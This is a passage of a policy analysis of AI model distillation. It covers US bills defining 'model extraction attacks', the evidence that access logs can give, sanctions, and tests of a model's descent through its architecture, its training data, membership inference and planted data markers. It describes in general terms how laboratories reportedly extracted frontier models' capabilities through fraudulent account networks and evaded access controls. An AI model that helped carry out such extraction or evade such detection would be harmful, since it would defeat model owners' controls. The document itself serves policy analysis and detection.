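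The White House endorsed the general accusation on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum named no companies and imposed no penalties. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists its four commitments: to tell AI companies about attackers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios acknowledged that the distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, although they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost.

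The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S.", Newsday reported. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, added that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Neither remark addressed the accounts or traffic that Anthropic had described. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models.

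In July Kratsios made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

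### How the two bills define an attack

Two bills in the U.S. Congress would penalise extraction: the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (S. 5252). They define a "model extraction attack" almost identically.

An attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model, that meets at least one of three conditions: it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions; it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or it breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model. A foreign laboratory that opened an account in its own name, from a permitted country, would therefore still commit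 an attack if it trained a model on the outputs in breach of those terms.

Laboratories seldom announce why they are asking questions, so both bills let officials infer the purpose from the circumstances. They list four examples:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the activity;
- a concentration on specific capabilities;
- the coordinated use of several accounts;
- a correlation with the development timeline of another model.

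Anthropic's account of MiniMax includes all four. But volume is only evidence of purpose, and neither bill sets a minimum. A student in Canada who fine-tuned a hobby model on a hundred of Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would arguably meet the definition, though a court might decide that a hundred answers are too few to extract a "capability". Neither bill defines that word.

Both bills exclude from their definition of an attack any training that complies with the model's terms or that its owner has expressly authorised. If Anthropic sold a Chinese laboratory the right to train on Claude's answers, the laboratory would not be committing an attack, however capable its model became. The definition therefore protects the owner's control over its model but does not limit the spread of the model's capabilities. A government that wanted to stop the owner of a controlled model from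 authorising such training would need a separate rule.

Small differences in wording could matter in court. The House bill applies its three conditions to "such querying", although the definition does not mention querying earlier. The Senate bill refers to "such extraction", which more easily covers other ways of taking a model's capabilities, such as copying its weights from a server.

Both bills also penalise only foreign persons and protect only models with American owners. A French company could face sanctions for training on Claude's answers without permission, but an American start-up could not. A treaty would presumably have to protect both sides' models, but Chinese laboratories that publish their weights would gain little from a definition limited to closed-source models.

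### Evidence from access logs

Officials can establish an attack under these definitions without examining the suspect model. They need the provider's access logs, which record who sent each request, when, from where and with what payment details. Three of the four circumstances that indicate purpose appear in the logs, and the fourth requires comparing the logs with another company's release schedule.

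Logs can show how a laboratory got the answers, but tests on the student model, such as those by Ko and colleagues, generally cannot. Logs can also reveal an extraction campaign before the student model exists, as they did with MiniMax.

However, a log ends when the provider delivers the answer, so it can't show whether the laboratory trained on it, used it to evaluate a model or threw it away. It also can't show how much the student model gained. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. If an agreement requires proof of training as well as access, the owner could take the questions for a test like Chen and Du's from its logs.

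Detecting extraction is also a statistical problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Newsday that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a detection system with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with ten million honest accounts could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. That may be tolerable when staff review each case before closing an account, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for sanctions.

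The model's owner may not hold the logs. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with model providers. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many companies' models, can use their own credentials with those companies rather than the customer's. A laboratory that spreads its queries across several of these services leaves only part of the record with each.

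According to Just Security, American developers have shared some information about attackers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this. Both bills would let owners report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, which could then combine their evidence. Just Security also recommends antitrust guidance so that companies could compare indicators of an attack directly.

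### Optional and mandatory penalties

Each bill requires an assessment of who has carried out extraction attacks or knowingly sold fraudulent access, due within 180 days of enactment, and creates a public list of attackers. The House text originally assigned the assessment to the State Department, but a committee amendment moved it to Commerce, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The bills differ in what happens after that.

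| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of officials votes on whether to list the attacker | Commerce must list the attacker |
| Attacks that can lead to listing under the bill | Attacks after the first assessment | Attacks before or after the first assessment |
| Blocking the attacker's property | The President may do it | The President must do it |
| Presidential waiver | None, because blocking is optional | Available if the President certifies that it is in the national interest and explains why to Congress |

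Under the House bill's timing rule, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would not lead to a listing vote because they took place before the assessment. The President could still block the laboratories' property, and Commerce could list the laboratories under its existing powers.

Just Security defends the optional penalties as a source of leverage. The President could delay sanctions, make them conditional on a laboratory's conduct or bargain over them with Beijing, whereas mandatory sanctions would remove those choices. The Senate bill's waiver preserves some of this flexibility. Officials would also have some discretion earlier, because the duty to list a company arises only after they have identified it as an attacker.

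A recent delay helps explain why senators might prefer a duty. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Under the BLADE Act, the administration would need a waiver and a written explanation to Congress to hold off on a company that officials had identified as an attacker.

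### What happens to the distilled model

Neither bill restricts the model that an attacker trains, the people who use it, or later models built on it. A listing would make it harder for the laboratory to buy American chips and other controlled items, but the laboratory could still keep its model, sell access to it, and publish its weights.

Blocking sanctions would reach further because they prohibit dealings in the laboratory's property by Americans or in the United States. Just Security expects them to disrupt payments, hosting and licensing agreements, and to raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models with permissive licences. Such a firm may already have the weights on its own servers and owe the laboratory nothing, and neither bill states whether it could keep using them.

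If a laboratory distilled Claude and published the student's weights, Commerce could list the laboratory. A Singaporean company could still fine-tune the student, and an Indian company could train a third model on the student's answers. Neither company would have queried Claude, so neither would have committed an attack on it. The Indian company wouldn't have committed an attack on the student either, because the student is not a closed-source model. Both companies would gain Claude's capabilities, but only the laboratory would have committed a violation.

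Extracted capabilities may already be spreading beyond the companies that extracted them. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, argues that other Chinese laboratories are adopting these capabilities through open-weight releases and published techniques. Restrictions on particular companies cannot easily stop that spread, but they may still deter the next extraction campaign, which is the bills' main purpose.

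IAPS points out that the House bill would even let American federal agencies use models made through extraction. IAPS proposes an amendment that would bar agencies from using any AI model developed by an "entity of concern", with exemptions for national security and research. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would restrict models based on who developed them rather than how they were made. The bill's definition of "entity of concern" includes every company based in China, so the amendment would exclude even Chinese models with no link to extraction.

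Other proposals in Congress restrict models directly. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which two House members introduced on 1 October, would prohibit federal agencies from using AI models developed by foreign entities of concern and from buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would stop the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Zhou, the section also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from the restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. To keep modified or distilled copies out of military systems, the drafters had to go back to defining models by what they were derived from.

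### Open-weight parents and authorised resellers

A ban on extraction also does not protect a controlled model with published weights. Both bills cover only closed-source models, which they define as models whose key technical information the owner has not willingly shared. If a thief leaked Claude's weights, Claude would still be protected, because Anthropic would not have shared them willingly. But if a government restricted an open-weight model, any foreign laboratory could train on its answers without committing an attack, even if the model's licence prohibited this.

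Authorised resellers create another gap. Both bills penalise "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign sellers who knowingly give entities of concern access to models that location restrictions would otherwise deny them. That definition excludes American resellers, as well as foreign ones that don't know what their customers are doing.

Suppose a laboratory buys access openly from a cloud company in a permitted country, and the cloud company's terms don't mention training. The laboratory has evaded no controls and used no false credentials, so only the third condition could apply. Under the Senate bill, only terms set by the model's owner count. If the laboratory never agreed to those terms, it could argue that it had not violated them. The House bill also counts terms set by an authorised provider, but this helps only if those terms ban such training. A drafter could require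 every authorised reseller to pass on the owner's ban and to keep logs.

### The dispute over breadth and due process

The third condition has been criticized because private companies write the terms that determine whether it applies. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, by Maldonado, explains why the Center for Data Innovation supports the House bill but wants it narrowed. Terms of service differ between companies, change often and prohibit some conduct that poses little or no security risk. The same training could therefore be an attack on one company's model but lawful with another's, or become an attack when a company updates its terms. Maldonado would define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities, and would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing.

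IAPS takes the opposite view of what makes distillation wrongful. Its first memo on the subject, *AI Distillation Attacks* (March 2026), distinguishes attacks from legitimate use by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of a provider's terms. On this account, attackers commonly use fraud, but distillation can be an attack without it.

The argument for sanctions in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* fits the narrower definition better. The article responds to the charge that American developers are hypocritical because they trained their models on web pages whose terms may have prohibited it. Part of its response is that the Chinese laboratories deliberately evaded access restrictions through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. This distinguishes the February campaigns from web scraping, but it would not apply to a laboratory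 that opened an honest account and ignored the terms. The article's other argument, that extracted capabilities could reach the Chinese military, would apply to that laboratory, and also to one that had the owner's permission.

Maldonado's definition would still cover all three campaigns as Anthropic described them. It would not cover an honest account holder who broke the terms, but the model's owner could sue or ban that person. This definition seems to me the better starting point for an agreement between governments, because states are more likely to agree that fraud is wrong than to enforce whatever terms a foreign company writes.

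The second objection is that the public list of attackers would probably depend on evidence from AI companies, which compete with the laboratories they accuse. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each designation, even if it keeps sources and methods secret. Without one, she argues, officials could harm wrongly identified organisations and invite legal challenges abroad.

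Just Security replies that the House bill would improve on current practice. Officials already build sanctions cases on undisclosed and often classified records. Existing rules let them add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The bill's report to Congress, public list and annual updates would at least give others a record to scrutinise, including findings about each laboratory's methods and use of distillation.

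That addresses concerns about congressional oversight well, but it is less help to a company that officials have wrongly identified. Both bills would let the government put its evidence in a classified annex and would bar it from publishing an owner's confidential information without permission. Neither sets a standard of proof for the assessment or gives the accused company a right to see the logs or respond before its name appears. An agreement could give an independent examiner confidential access to the logs to check the attribution without exposing customers' data or detection methods.

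IAPS's later memo proposes increasing the consequences of being identified as an attacker by treating every identified attacker as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft. This would help make it possible to use a 2022 law that requires the President to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. IAPS had acknowledged in March that treating the extraction of a model's capabilities as trade-secret theft would be a novel interpretation. Maldonado's case for testing the evidence first becomes stronger when an assessment automatically leads to heavier penalties.

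### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 43–0 on 22 April. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to attach it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which kept the same definition of an attack. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the bill, and urged the government to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bill would have the standards agency NIST develop this guidance.

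Commerce has not announced any Entity List action over distillation. In late November it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, and *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) described one of the seven as an Alibaba subsidiary. But the official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), was the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

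AI companies have themselves made extraction harder. In October Anthropic limited customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, restricted suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. According to Zhou, Anthropic said these steps had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, though with some drawbacks for legitimate users. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Chinese laboratory Z.AI had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

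## Copied architecture and shared training data as tests of descent

A developer can copy a controlled model's architecture, or train another model on the same data, without reusing the controlled model's weights or collecting its answers. An architecture test would catch the first and a data test would catch the second.

The case for restricting designs is that finding them takes many experiments. To choose between two attention mechanisms, a developer has to train a network with each and compare the results, then do the same for the number of layers, their width and many other settings. A rival who gets the finished design can skip these experiments. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, describes one in which DeepSeek compared attention designs for its V2 model and chose one that needed less memory than the standard design and performed slightly better.

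American export law already has a category for this kind of know-how. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency, reproduces the Export Administration Regulations' definition of "technology", which includes diagrams, engineering designs and specifications needed to develop a controlled item. "Development" includes design research, according to SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from an American national laboratory. An internal document that describes an unpublished architecture and gives the test results behind each choice fits both descriptions.

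Two conditions narrow the category. First, the technology must be "required" for an item on the Commerce Control List, as the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* explains. The regulations define "required" technology as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A new attention mechanism might qualify, but a decision to use 61 layers probably would not. The list no longer has an entry for model weights, so no design can be "required" for a listed model.

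The other condition is that the architecture is secret. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once its owner has made it public without restricting its further distribution, so anyone may copy an architecture from a conference paper. Developers who release weights nearly always release the architecture too, because nobody can run the weights without it. An architecture test therefore makes sense mainly for closed-weight models.

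### What an examiner can compare

Comparing the designs of two open-weight models takes minutes, because each comes with a short configuration file with its settings. The file for the DeepSeek-V3 design on Hugging Face lists 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,168 (the number of values that represent each token) and 128 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. In most layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and an additional "shared" expert always runs.

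If the file were missing, an examiner could work out most of these settings from the sizes of the weight matrices, but not how many experts the router picks. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a separate file that an examiner can compare directly. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a public tool Raschka built that shows two models' diagrams and settings side by side.

A suspected derivative is harder to examine if its weights are closed, because its developer has to disclose the design. The controlled model's owner would also have to show the examiner its own secret design. Even a complete comparison would only show that the two designs match, which can happen for many reasons besides descent.

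### Yi and the Llama design

In November 2023 a Hugging Face user called ehartford pointed out that Yi, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the same structure as Meta's Llama except for the names of two tensors, the arrays that hold a model's weights (TechNode, 2023). 01.AI agreed to rename them. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama.

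EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread the discussion. The user had asked for the new names so that software written for Llama would also run Yi. Llama 2 differs in a handful of components from the 2017 transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and Meta invented none of those components. Google researchers published Llama 2's activation function in 2020 and its way of sharing work between attention heads in 2023. Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, published the model's method of tracking word positions in 2021. 01.AI could have assembled the same design from the literature. It also built its own English and Chinese dataset, and EleutherAI considers the data far more important than the architecture to how a model turns out.

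The new names created a different confusion, because readers may take the label "LlamaForCausalLM" to mean that a model descends from Llama. Software for Llama looks for this label in the configuration file. A Hugging Face discussion opened by the user JosephusCheung, *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, says the label means that Yi uses the Llama architecture, not that it derives from Llama.

Zhu and colleagues tried out their weight tests on 21 models that all have the design of Llama-7B. An architecture test would call all 210 pairs of these models related, when only 69 are, so it would be wrong about two-thirds of them. That is not a general error rate, because Zhu and colleagues chose the models for their common design. But it does show that once a design becomes popular, a match is almost no evidence of where the weights came from.

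### Models that follow DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, and other companies soon built on its design. Raschka describes Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, as basically the same architecture with more experts and fewer attention heads. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Raschka finds that it has the same architecture as V3, except that it has half as many experts, each twice as large.

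The table below combines Raschka's account and the DeepSeek configuration file with figures from Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.deepseekV3*, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the specification site ApX and Moonshot's documentation.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Hidden size | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
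| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Experts per layer, besides the shared one | 256 | 384 | 128 |
| Experts the router picks for each token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 129,280 | About 160,000 | 131,072 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 673 billion |
| Weights in use for each token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 39 billion |

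Mistral (2025) gives slightly higher totals, 675 billion and 41 billion, because it includes the part of the model that processes images.

Raschka thinks Mistral probably trained its model from scratch, since it uses its own tokenizer. That is a sensible inference but not proof, because a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of its weights. Zhang and Goldstein did this with a Qwen model, and their test still detected the reuse after enough training. Both models' weights are public, so an examiner could settle the question by comparing them.

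The resemblances go well beyond these three models. SK Telecom's *A.X K2*, a Korean model from 2026, has the same numbers of experts as DeepSeek-V3 and is within 3% of its total size. Raschka finds the designs of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model very similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, looks much like Qwen3, but Raschka thinks its developers mostly carried the design over from their own Olmo 2 rather than borrowing it.

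Suppose a government restricted DeepSeek-V3 and all models "with the same architecture". Read literally, the phrase requires every setting to match. It would exclude Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3, but also DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek made by further training models in the V3 line and which has a different attention mechanism. The phrase "substantially similar architecture" would cover V3.2, but also models from Moonshot, Mistral, SK Telecom and perhaps Meta. No degree of similarity separates the descendants from the rest, because Mistral's model, which was developed independently, is closer to V3 in some respects than V3.2 is. Researchers who build provenance tests avoid this problem by leaving architecture out of their definition of descent. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count two models as unrelated if neither was made from the other, however similar their architectures are.

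### South Korea's rule on independent design

The South Korean government has had to apply a rule about design in a contest where companies building national AI models compete for government support. The contest notice, which Digital Today quotes, requires the developer to have done everything "from model design to pre-training" and excludes derivatives made by fine-tuning a foreign model.

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the five teams then in the contest. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry's technical standard called for self-developed architectures, data and learning processes, but that Naver failed on the narrower point of using another model's trained weights instead of starting from newly initialised ones. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected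 Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), Naver took the weights, unmodified, from the part of Alibaba's Qwen that turns images into numbers.

Complaints about design had less effect. According to Digital Today, critics said SK Telecom's earlier model, A.X K1, partly resembled a DeepSeek model, and the company answered that the resemblance was in the code that runs the model. SK Telecom and another team, Upstage, both advanced. A ministry official said the evaluators had raised such points about both teams and reflected them in the scores, but had not treated them as decisive.

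The ministry then clarified its criteria for the second round in August, which again required independent development from architecture design through training (Money Today, 2026). Money Today reported that Motif Technologies, which had joined the contest after the first round, earned high marks for designing its own architecture and tokenizers. But the ministry dropped only Motif out of the four teams, and it kept SK Telecom, whose model has the same expert counts as DeepSeek-V3. So even a government that wanted original designs ended up enforcing a rule about weights and treating design as one consideration among several.

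The contest also led to a false accusation that arose from a common design. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, the head of another Korean AI company, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he relied on a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights. These are scaling factors that keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range.

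LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two sets of them look alike. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the entries in two unrelated lists vary independently around the same mean *m*, with standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about

*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²),

which comes to 0.968 when *s* is 18% of *m*. Two independent models could easily score that high.

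Upstage presented its full training record the next day at a public session, which it broadcast live. Ko apologised on 3 January, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes a concession that layer similarity alone cannot show whether two models share weights. Upstage cleared its name in three days because it had kept its records and was willing to show them publicly. A company with trade secrets to protect might have needed a confidential examiner.

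### Published designs and stolen ones

A developer who reads DeepSeek's paper and one who bribes an engineer for the same specification end up with identical configuration files. They differ in how they got the design, and the evidence for that is outside the model, in file transfers, messages, staff who changed employers, and dated drafts.

A match means more if the controlled model's design is still secret, because the suspect's developer can't claim to have copied it from a publication. Even then, a match in dimensions is weaker evidence than it seems, because independent developers choose from the same short list of sizes, often for the same engineering reasons. DeepSeek-V3's main dimensions, for example, include 7,168, 18,432, 2,048 and 1,536, all multiples of 512, because chips handle such sizes efficiently. A match on an unusual, unpublished component would be stronger evidence than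 any number of matching dimensions.

An agreement meant to protect secret designs would therefore do better to restrict taking them. It could count a model as a derivative if its developer knowingly built it from a misappropriated design, and use the architectural match to confirm that the developer used that design. Without evidence of the taking, a match should not be enough to classify the model as a derivative. The rule would also need a cut-off date, since a developer who starts work after the owner has published the design can get it legitimately.

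### The case for a data test

Suppose a government laboratory holds unpublished measurements of how particular mutations change the way a virus spreads, and a company trains a controlled model on them. A second company obtains the measurements and trains a network of its own design on them, starting from random weights and without using the first model's outputs. The second model may be just as dangerous as the first, but tests for reused weights, training on outputs, and copied architecture would all miss it.

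In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and were resistant to relearning it during up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the training data was an important source of the ability but not the only one.

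Inspectors can't rely on developers to tell them what a model was trained on, because fewer developers now disclose it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. For Yi, a typical case, the European Open Source AI Index lists the base model's data as undocumented, apart from a mention of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An inspector would usually have to look for evidence in the model itself.

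### Testing for one passage

Membership inference asks whether a particular passage was in a model's training data. A model tends to predict text it has trained on a little better than similar text it has not seen. The examiner measures the suspect's average loss per token on the passage and, much as in Rawat and colleagues' distillation test, subtracts it from the loss of a reference model, here one that did not train on the passage:

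score = *L*(reference, *x*) − *L*(suspect, *x*).

A high score suggests that the suspect model was trained on passage *x*. To set a threshold, the examiner scores passages known to be absent from the model's training data and picks a level that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

Membership inference has worked poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights, and most barely beat guessing. Developers train on enormous collections of text and show the model most passages only once or a few times, so each passage leaves little trace. Seen and unseen text are also hard to tell apart because a "new" passage may quote or closely resemble something in the training data.

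Hayes and colleagues made a stronger attempt in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained many reference models, some with the passages in question and some without. An inspector could rarely afford to do this for a leading commercial model. The attack worked better than chance, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

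If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.7 means that their averages are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the test would then detect only about 6% of the passages that the model had trained on.

### Testing for a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines many weak signals. The examiner needs passages from the dataset in question and others that its owner set aside and never released. The examiner scores every passage with the suspect model and tests whether the dataset's passages score higher on average than the held-out ones.

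Suppose the average scores of training passages and unseen passages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. A training passage would outscore an unseen one 53% of the time, which is useless for judging a single passage. But with 5,000 passages in each group, the gap between the averages is five standard errors, and the p-value is about 3 × 10^-7.

Maini and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They first used part of the data to learn which of many membership scores worked best on the suspect model, then ran the test on the rest. On the Pile, the public dataset the Pythia models were trained on, they distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and had no false positives. That threshold would be far too lenient for a finding against a company, but an examiner with more passages could use a stricter one.

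A small p-value is evidence that the two groups differ, but the difference may come from how the held-out group was chosen rather than from training on the dataset. If the dataset contains articles from 2024 and the held-out articles date from 2025, the suspect model may predict the older ones better because it was trained on other text from 2024. A tenth of a standard deviation is a very small gap, and a slight difference in date, subject or style could produce it as easily as training on the dataset could. Adding more passages makes the p-value smaller but doesn't remove this bias.

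Such differences in date have misled researchers. Duan and colleagues traced some earlier successes of membership inference to them. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr then separated the "seen" passages from the "unseen" ones on several standard benchmarks better than the published attacks did, without consulting any model.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, turns this into a general objection. To know a test's false positive rate, an examiner must know how the suspect model would have scored if its developer had left out the data in question. Nobody can find that out without repeating the whole training run, and outsiders can't repeat it because they don't know what else was in the training data. Other models are a poor substitute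 because they differ in many other ways too. The objection applies to any test in which the examiner picks the comparison after the fact.

An owner can meet the objection by choosing passages at random to hold out before releasing or sharing the dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the owner then has to plan ahead, give up some training data, and keep the held-out passages private, because a developer who trained on them as well as the rest would erase the difference between the two groups. Outsiders therefore can't check the result for themselves. Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test, based on the order of the training data, needs no held-out passages, but it traces a particular training run rather than a dataset.

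Many owners did not set aside held-out passages in advance. For them, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao et al., 2025) proposed having a language model write the missing passages and correcting for the remaining differences between real and generated text. The paper reported high detection and few false positives. A developer accused on this basis could reasonably dispute whether the correction had removed every difference. That objection is harder to make when the held-out passages were chosen at random.

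### Why common data makes most models relatives

Even with a perfect test for shared training data, a rule that restricted every model trained on any of the controlled model's data would cover nearly every language model, including those released before the controlled model. Most large language models are trained on the same public sources, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and public code. If two developers each chose 10 trillion tokens at random from the same 20 trillion, half of each developer's training data would also be in the other's.

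Requiring a minimum overlap in training data would not help much, because the overlap is large even between unrelated models and may be tiny for the models of concern. The two independent versions of Pythia 1.4B described earlier trained on nearly the same text, but neither was derived from the other. The virus measurements might come to only a few million tokens in a collection of ten trillion.

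The rule becomes workable if it names a specific dataset that is secret and easy to identify. If the dataset is secret, a developer can't credibly claim to have found it on the web. With a clear list of its contents, an examiner knows what to test for, and investigators can start from a record of who received copies. The definition should specify whether it includes translated, summarised or otherwise reworked versions, which a passage-by-passage test may miss. Answers from a teacher model trained on the data are better left to an output test.

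### Planted markers

The owner can make such a dataset much easier to trace by planting random markers in it. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and inserts it in the dataset. The owner then deposits the full list and a record of the chosen string with an inspectorate. Later, an examiner measures how well the suspect model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the developer never used the dataset, the planted string has the same chance as any other, one in 1,000, of being the one the model predicts best.

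Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr recommend this kind of test because drawing the string at random provides a valid comparison, which ordinary membership inference lacks. The 999 unused strings show how the model treats strings it has never seen. Depositing the list in advance also stops an owner from searching for a favourable string afterwards. If the owner plants a different string in each recipient's copy, a match may show whose copy leaked.

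This works only if the model has learned the marker. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia tested whether BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, had learned random-looking strings that happened to occur in its training data. They reported that they could reliably detect strings that occurred at least about 90 times. A string planted once would probably leave no usable trace.

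Markers spread through the wording of a dataset can be more sensitive. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi made several reworded versions of each document, released one and kept the others private. They tested whether a model assigned higher probabilities to the released versions. The test detected datasets that had appeared in training only once and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. Like dataset inference, it gets its strength from averaging over many passages, but here each passage has its own closely matched control. Rewording suits essays and test questions better than laboratory measurements, where a changed figure could spoil the data.

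The owner has to insert markers before the data leaves their control, so markers can't help with a dataset that has already spread. Ordinary data cleaning may also remove odd or repeated strings, so failing to find a marker is poor evidence that a developer didn't use the data. If a marked passage reaches the public web, later models may learn it from there even if their developers never used the owner's dataset. The owner would need to watch for leaks and retire any marker that had become public.

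These markers also differ from a canary, a secret string that the owner trains the controlled model to memorise. A canary helps trace models built from the controlled model's weights. As Kuditipudi and colleagues note, using a canary requires the owner to alter the model, while a marked dataset leaves a trace in any model that learns from it.

A clear marker match can therefore support a finding that the suspect model's developer trained it on the controlled dataset or a copy of it, without any comparison of weights or designs. But the match links the suspect model only to the data, not to the controlled model. An architecture match can't support a finding of descent without separate evidence of how the developer got the design. If negotiators are concerned about the data, they could list the dataset as a restricted item and restrict models trained on it. The American rules on foreign-made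 models similarly covered weights based on the chips used to produce them.

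## Capability equivalence, whatever the model's origin

A government worried about the virus model described above could ignore where its developer got the measurements and restrict every model that predicts the effects of mutations as well as that one does. This is the capability test, or capability equivalence, under which a model's ancestry doesn't matter.

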